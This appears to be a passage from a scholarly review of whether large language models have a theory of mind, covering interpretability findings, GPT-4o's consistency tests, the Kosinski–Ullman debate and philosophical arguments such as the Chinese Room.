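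Responses to particular verbs can't explain all of these results. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a router found with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it isn't tied to one word. Changing who saw the painting also changed the answer, even though the verb stayed the same. But the "think" vector shows that the verb also has an effect, which may dominate when the character's knowledge has only a weak one.

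The findings therefore fit best with the view that models handle beliefs using general mechanisms for binding and for separating sources, and that some verb associations sometimes interfere. None of these studies has shown that a component found in one kind of story controls answers in a very different kind. Zhu and colleagues asked a different question about the same stories. Steele and colleagues replaced colours with materials and stated beliefs with inferred ones, but used only three short templates. Prakash and colleagues used a different collection of stories and found similar steps, but in different subspaces.

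If a model uses one shared mechanism for beliefs, a router found using the story about Anna's cup should also switch the model's answers about a moved bottle of wine, a mislabelled bag of popcorn and a conversation that somebody missed. Researchers could test this with existing tools. Repeating the search on OLMo 2's checkpoints would show when each component appears, and could show whether the 13B model's late improvement on false beliefs comes from better use of what characters see or from a stronger "think" vector.

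## Whether success amounts to a mental model

A language model could reliably distinguish a character's belief about a cup from the facts, yet be unable to do the same outside stories of that kind. Correct answers on those stories are therefore not enough to amount to a mental model, which has to work across many different questions and situations.

Suppose David is out when Marta moves the wine from the garage to the fridge. A reader with a mental model will give answers that fit together: David thinks the wine is in the garage, he will look there, and he will be surprised. The reader will also cope with stories unlike any they have read, and will connect perception, belief and action in the right order. What David saw determines what he believes, and his belief leads him to act only when combined with something he wants. If he doesn't want wine, he won't go to the garage for it, even if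 he thinks the wine is there.

This kind of coherence differs from accuracy. A reader who wrongly thinks David watched the move will get every question about him wrong, but the answers will still agree with each other. Suppose a model answers each of two linked questions correctly 80% of the time. If it works out each answer separately, both will be right in 64% of stories and both wrong in 4%, so they will agree in 68%. If it takes both from a single account of David's belief, they will agree in every story, even though its accuracy on each question is still 80%. Researchers can therefore look for a mental model in a respondent's mistakes as well as its successes.

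### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues describe attributing mental states as a function *f* that takes an observed action *A* and returns a mental state *M*. A language model has its own function *f*′, which returns *M*′. One can ask whether the answers match (*M*′ = *M*) or whether the computations match (*f*′ = *f*). Hu and colleagues add the stricter claim that the shared computation is a theory of how mental states cause actions, which the respondent uses in reverse to infer the likely mental state behind an action.

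Researchers can reach opposite verdicts on one model, and both could be correct, because some are judging its answers and others the computations behind them. GPT-4 solved most of Kosinski's tasks but failed Shapira and colleagues' stories about transparent containers. A researcher comparing its answers with people's could conclude from the first result that they match well, though imperfectly. One interested in its computations could conclude from the second that GPT-4 got its right answers by some method other than modeling mental states.

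The distinction doesn't explain the whole disagreement. If people get the transparent-bag story right and a model gets it wrong, the model's behaviour doesn't match theirs. The two sides therefore also disagree about which stories should count. They could settle some of that by agreeing on a set of stories and testing people on it before testing any model.

Hu and colleagues want evaluations to focus on computations, but a mental model doesn't have to work the way the human one does. Matching the human computation wouldn't be enough to show that a language model has a mental model either, because nobody is sure how people work out what others think. People may use a theory of how mental states cause actions, and reason backwards from the actions they see. Psychologists have also proposed that people imagine themselves in another's position, or that they read mental states directly from visible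 features. If people often do the last of these, a language model could copy them exactly without having a theory.

A language model's mental model doesn't have to match the human one, which weakens a common argument against the models. *Artificial theory of mind in large language models* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the neural basis and development of human theory of mind with their counterparts in language models. It concludes that the performance is similar but the internal processes are essentially different. That is good evidence against a shared computation, but it doesn't settle whether the models have a mental model of their own.

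### Do GPT-4o's judgements fit one causal model?

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, designed a test that doesn't require a model to resemble people. They looked for a single causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, whatever form it takes, and gave it three properties:

- It is coherent, so it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically to predict actions.
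- It is abstract, so it makes equivalent predictions in situations that differ only on the surface.
- It is consistent, so the beliefs it infers from an action would lead it to predict that action.

To test coherence, the researchers invented a small world in which a character called Jason has a closed box beside him and a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents, and he likes at least one of the fruits. He can go to one container and take one fruit. They gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket".

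They compared these predictions with several sets of rules. Under the human-like rules, Jason crosses the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing but the fruit he dislikes and the basket holds something better. GPT-4o's predictions matched these rules best. The test is easy, however, because what the containers really hold makes no difference to Jason's choice. That leaves 27 combinations of belief and desire, and "basket" is right for only four, so always answering "box" would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o's predictions matched that strategy less well than the human-like rules, so it was taking some account of what Jason thought and wanted.

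To test abstraction, the researchers moved the problem to a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or an action-romance. The early film corresponds to the box and the late one to the basket. If GPT-4o used one abstract model, its predictions in the two settings should have been almost perfectly correlated, but the correlation was 0.48.

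The low figure for GPT-4o is weak evidence that it lacked an abstract model, because the two worlds are not quite equivalent. If Jason dislikes oranges, he can still take an apple from a box that holds both fruits, but if he dislikes romance, he can't watch only the action half of an action-romance. A coherent reasoner might therefore predict that he goes to the nearby box in the fruit version but waits for a pure action film in the film version. If the reasoner assumes that he avoids any film with a genre he dislikes, its yes-or-no predictions in the two worlds have a correlation of only 0.41.

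GPT-4o also had to infer Jason's mental states from his choice. Its inferences about his beliefs were similar in the two worlds, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation was only 0.18 for desires and 0.39 when it had to infer both together. The mixed films complicate these comparisons too, because choosing a mixed film is stronger evidence of a person's tastes than opening a mixed box.

### Running the predictions backwards

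The consistency test avoids this problem because it compares GPT-4o's judgements within a single world. Suppose Jason likes apples and dislikes oranges, and he walks past the box to the basket. He must think the box holds only oranges. A respondent with one causal model should infer this belief from Jason's action, and should predict the same action when told what he believes.

Muchovej and colleagues scored this in two ways. The strict measure reverses GPT-4o's own predictions with Bayes' rule:

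*P*(belief | action, desire) ∝ *P*(action | belief, desire) × *P*(belief)

Two of the nine possible pairs of beliefs about the box and basket would lead Jason to cross the room. If all nine are equally likely beforehand, each of those two should have a probability of one half once he crosses. The researchers compared probabilities calculated this way with the ones GPT-4o gave when asked directly. The more generous measure only checks whether GPT-4o predicts Jason's action when given back an inferred belief or desire.

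GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect scores the researchers expected on both measures, in both worlds. They conclude that its predictions of actions are "unrelated" to its inferences about mental states. This conclusion is too strong, because a score well short of perfect can still show a relationship.

Perfect scores may also have been impossible. In a sixth of the questions about Jason's beliefs, he likes both fruits but still takes the longer walk to the basket, which no belief would make him do under the human-like rules. More than a quarter of the questions about his desires have the same problem. For example, if he thinks both containers hold apples, no combination of tastes explains the longer walk. Unless the scoring left such cases out, someone who followed the human-like rules perfectly would have failed them too.

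The researchers didn't test people because they wanted to allow for a theory of mind unlike the human one. Without human results, however, it is unclear how much inconsistency is normal for a respondent that has a theory of mind. They tested only the May 2024 version of one model and took its predictions directly from its probabilities, so it couldn't reason before answering. They expect other models to perform similarly, but allow that larger ones trained on more data might develop a theory of mind.

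This experiment tests whether success amounts to a mental model more directly than any false-belief task does, and its results are some evidence against a single causal model in GPT-4o. To overturn that conclusion, a language model would have to score as consistently as the questions allow and make matching predictions in two worlds that really are equivalent. An easy way to make the two worlds equivalent would be to replace the action-romance with a cinema that shows an action film and a romance at the same time, so that Jason could choose between them.

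*Doing Things with Words* (2025) reports a related failure in GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model. It was poor at choosing actions that suited the context, and it did no better on questions about simple beliefs than on questions about beliefs about beliefs. The paper takes the lack of a difference between the two kinds of question as a sign that the model wasn't attributing beliefs. But when accuracy is low on both, it has little room to fall further on the harder questions, so the lack of a difference is weak evidence.

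### How much one failure should count

Ullman argued that a model's failure on a trivially altered story should outweigh a high average score. Kosinski, who had tested models on 40 tasks, replied that Ullman had picked two of them and written eight stories that one model failed. He argued that a few failures don't prove that a model can't solve any such tasks, and can't be used to estimate what proportion it can solve.

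Ullman accepted that the model had solved some belief tasks and asked how, so the reply works only against someone who claims that a model can't solve any. If the model used a general procedure for working out beliefs, that procedure should have covered the altered stories as well. A single clear failure can therefore refute the claim that it used one, however many tasks it solves.

The argument depends on the premise that the altered story requires only theory of mind. Kosinski denies this, giving the example of a poor child who failed an item on an intelligence test because it required knowing what a regatta is. Similarly, a model might fail the story about a transparent bag because it doesn't understand transparency. Pi and colleagues' results partly support him, since GPT-4 usually succeeded once they repaired the stories by spelling out the missing inference.

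People make errors too. Someone who knows how to multiply may get a long multiplication wrong without paper, and the people Strachan and colleagues tested failed half of the altered stories. If a mistake proved that a respondent lacked theory of mind, many adults would lack it. Psychologists still credit those adults with the ability because there is other evidence for it, such as their success under easier conditions. A language model's errors can be excused in the same way only if it also succeeds once the extra demands are removed. If it still fails on a short story that states every physical fact and that attentive people answer correctly, that would count heavily against its having theory of mind.

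### Whether the tests measure the same thing in a model

A psychological test has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability it is meant to measure. Validity depends partly on who takes the test. A four-year-old who correctly predicts where Sally will look can't have read thousands of retellings of the story, so psychologists never had to rule out that explanation for a child's success. Muchovej and colleagues point out that tests for children control for cues that might mislead researchers about children, but not for similarity to the vast text a language model is trained on.

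Hu and colleagues give an example of a right answer for the wrong reason. Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens. Kosinski's reversed stories guard against this particular shortcut.

A model can also fail a false-belief test without lacking theory of mind. Children usually watch puppets act out the story, and they can ignore most of what is on the stage. In a written story, every detail seems relevant because the writer chose to mention it. Hu and colleagues cite an altered story in which a hard drive of audio files is "confusingly" labelled as video. The word suggests that someone will be confused, even though the computer engineer's boss then tells her what the drive contains. A model that expects her to be wrong may be responding to that hint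 rather than failing to track what she knows.

Kosinski thinks that anyone who accepts these tests for people must either accept that a model that passes them has theory of mind or admit that the tests don't measure it in children. Ullman rejects both options. He argues that when people judge what is in another mind, they consider both its answers and how it probably produced them. A perfect exam paper from a pupil who had the answer key is poor evidence of learning, but the exam can still be useful for the rest of the class. He concludes that scepticism about machines should be the default.

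This escapes the dilemma if there is reason to think that models have routes to the right answer that children lack. Evidence that the same scores go with the same wider abilities in models as in children would undermine it. Kosinski offers similar evidence. Across his 11 models, scores on the two types of false-belief task correlated at 0.98, which he takes as a sign that a single factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs, explains both.

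That correlation is limited evidence of a mental model. Eight of the 11 models solved almost nothing on either type of task, and GPT-4 was far ahead on both, so nearly any two tests that only good models pass would produce a similar correlation. GPT-4 also solved 90% of the tasks about misleading labels but only 60% of those about moved objects. Researchers could test this better by adding equally hard tasks that don't involve minds, then checking whether scores on the two types of belief task correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on the added tasks.

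### Simpler explanations

In a letter published in July 2025, Pang and colleagues draw on research into animals. Morgan's Canon, a principle from that research, recommends explaining an animal's behaviour by simpler mental abilities where possible. They acknowledge that the principle may lack justification and that refusing to consider associative learning is also a mistake. They ask for converging evidence from many kinds of test, as researchers have gathered for animals, before anyone credits models with theory of mind. Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply.

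Because scores jumped so suddenly, they also suggest that developers have probably trained or engineered newer models to solve such tasks. This is the weakest part of the letter. All-or-nothing scoring can turn gradual improvement into a jump, so the jump isn't good evidence of deliberate training. They propose that a model shows signs of such training when it wrongly infers that a character holds a false belief even though the container is transparent. But a model that had only learned from ordinary stories to expect mistaken characters would make the same error.

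Their better proposal is to use tasks whose whole pattern differs from anything published, rather than the same plot with new names and objects. Success on many such tasks would make associations with familiar stories an unlikely explanation. The call for simplicity is less decisive, because one general procedure may be simpler for a network than many separate associations.

"Pattern recognition" and a mental model may also be compatible. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains that if word predictability fully accounted for people's answers in false-belief tasks, theory of mind could in principle come from exposure to language alone. But researchers measure that predictability with a language model, which may itself track beliefs to predict the words. A perfect fit would show that language contains enough information to account for people's answers,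 but not how the model uses that information.

### Turing, Dennett and Searle's critics

Kosinski draws on an older debate about machines to support the favourable reading. Alan Turing and Daniel Dennett argued that behaviour is the only way to determine whether anyone else thinks. Turing observed that people politely assume others have minds. John Searle replied with the Chinese Room thought experiment, in which an English speaker follows written instructions for answering messages in Chinese. To people outside the room, the speaker seems to understand Chinese, but doesn't. Searle concluded that a computer, which also follows instructions, can't understand language.

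Some critics answer that the person and the instructions together might understand Chinese. Kosinski instead accepts Searle's verdict on the room but denies that it applies to a large network. His argument runs as follows:

1. Take the brain of a Chinese speaker and replace every neuron with a tiny Chinese Room that does exactly what the neuron did. The replica should still understand Chinese and have theory of mind, although none of the operators in the rooms does.
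2. Now start with one such room, which has no theory of mind, and add more until they form a network that predicts text and solves false-belief tasks. Keep adding and rearranging until it becomes the replica.
3. Theory of mind must appear somewhere along the way. It could appear before, when or after the network learns to solve the tasks.

Kosinski leaves readers to decide whether today's models have reached that point. The argument depends on its first step, which Searle would reject because he denies that copying a brain's formal operations is enough for understanding. If the step holds, the argument shows that a system made of parts that understand nothing can still have theory of mind. It gives no reason to think that any particular language model does, because the replica copies everything the brain does, whereas training on text rewards a network only for predicting the next word.

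*Understanding Large Language Models* rebuts another general objection, that a system trained only to predict words can't develop anything as complex as cognition. Evolution also selects for something simple, survival and reproduction, and it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. Again, this shows that a mental model is possible, but showing that language models have one requires evidence about the models themselves.

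Searle's question, whether a system understands anything, is also a separate one. A mental model is a structure with a particular function, so researchers can look for one without settling that question. With open language models, they also no longer have to rely on behaviour alone, as Turing and Dennett assumed they would. They can check whether something inside the network represents a character's belief and whether the network's answer depends on that representation.

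A further philosophical question is what it takes for internal activity to represent anything. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey four kinds of theory. According to these theories, roughly, a state represents a thing because it carries information about the thing, because the thing causes it, because relations among states mirror relations among things, or because its function is to represent the thing. They argue that language models meet key conditions of all four. But on their account, having beliefs also requires robust dispositions to act. They find some evidence of these dispositions, particularly in game-like settings, but judge it inconclusive.

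Their question is whether ChatGPT has beliefs of its own, and a system could represent Anna's belief about the cup without having any. The conclusion about representation still matters, because a mental model is made of representations. The choice of theory affects how to interpret the evidence from inside the models. A probe found information about Noor's belief in Mistral's attention heads, which is enough for representation on the first kind of theory. But strengthening the signal barely changed Mistral's answers, so it is doubtful that the signal's function was to supply the model with that information. The belief router in OLMo 2 more likely has that function, because the model's answers about beliefs collapsed without it.

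### A collection of overlapping sensitivities

*Understanding Large Language Models* argues that cognitive abilities vary in degree, even among people, so it is a misconception to treat theory of mind as something a model either has or lacks, as both sides often do. But saying that a model has "a degree of theory of mind" explains little unless we specify what varies.

Rivière and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that a model such as OLMo 2 may have several overlapping sensitivities, for example to who was absent, who was told something, where an object was first and whether the sentence contains "thinks". Each helps in many stories, but they can favor different answers. This position makes different predictions from the other two.

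| What researchers could observe | If there is one mental model | If there are only shortcuts for familiar tests | If there are overlapping sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked answers about one story | agree, even when wrong | often conflict when a question has an unfamiliar form | agree only if the same sensitivities settle both |
| An unfamiliar story | success if the model follows the events | failure | success if the story contains a cue the model already uses |
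| A cue that is irrelevant to the character in question | no effect | an effect only where the story resembles a known test | a similar shift in many kinds of story |
| Removing one component | harms belief questions of every kind | harms one kind of test | harms several kinds and spares others |

OLMo 2 13B's errors about Marta, who had moved the wine herself, are an example of the third row. If the effects of David's absence and of the word "thinks" come from separate sensitivities, the two together should multiply the odds of a wrong answer by about 22 (2.5 × 9).

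Two other results fit this position. GPT-4 could use what a character had been told but failed to infer what she would notice. GPT-4o made similar inferences about beliefs in the fruit and film worlds, but its inferences about desires differed between the two.

Muchovej and colleagues considered a neater alternative, in which a model has many narrow theories of mind, each complete within its own domain. That would explain poor transfer between the two worlds, but it also predicts consistency within each world, which GPT-4o didn't fully show. Overlapping sensitivities don't predict that consistency, because a cue that helps a model infer an action from a belief needn't help it infer a belief from an action.

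This position is weak because it can explain almost any result after the fact if one assumes enough sensitivities. To test it, researchers would have to measure how strongly a model responds to each cue in one set of stories, then use those measurements to predict its answers, including its mistakes, in stories that combine the cues in new ways. If the predictions failed because the model answered correctly even where the cues were misleading, and its answers to related questions were consistent with each other even when they were wrong, a single mental model would be the better explanation. If they failed because the model stopped responding to what characters knew as soon as the plot became unfamiliar, that would be evidence for shortcuts.
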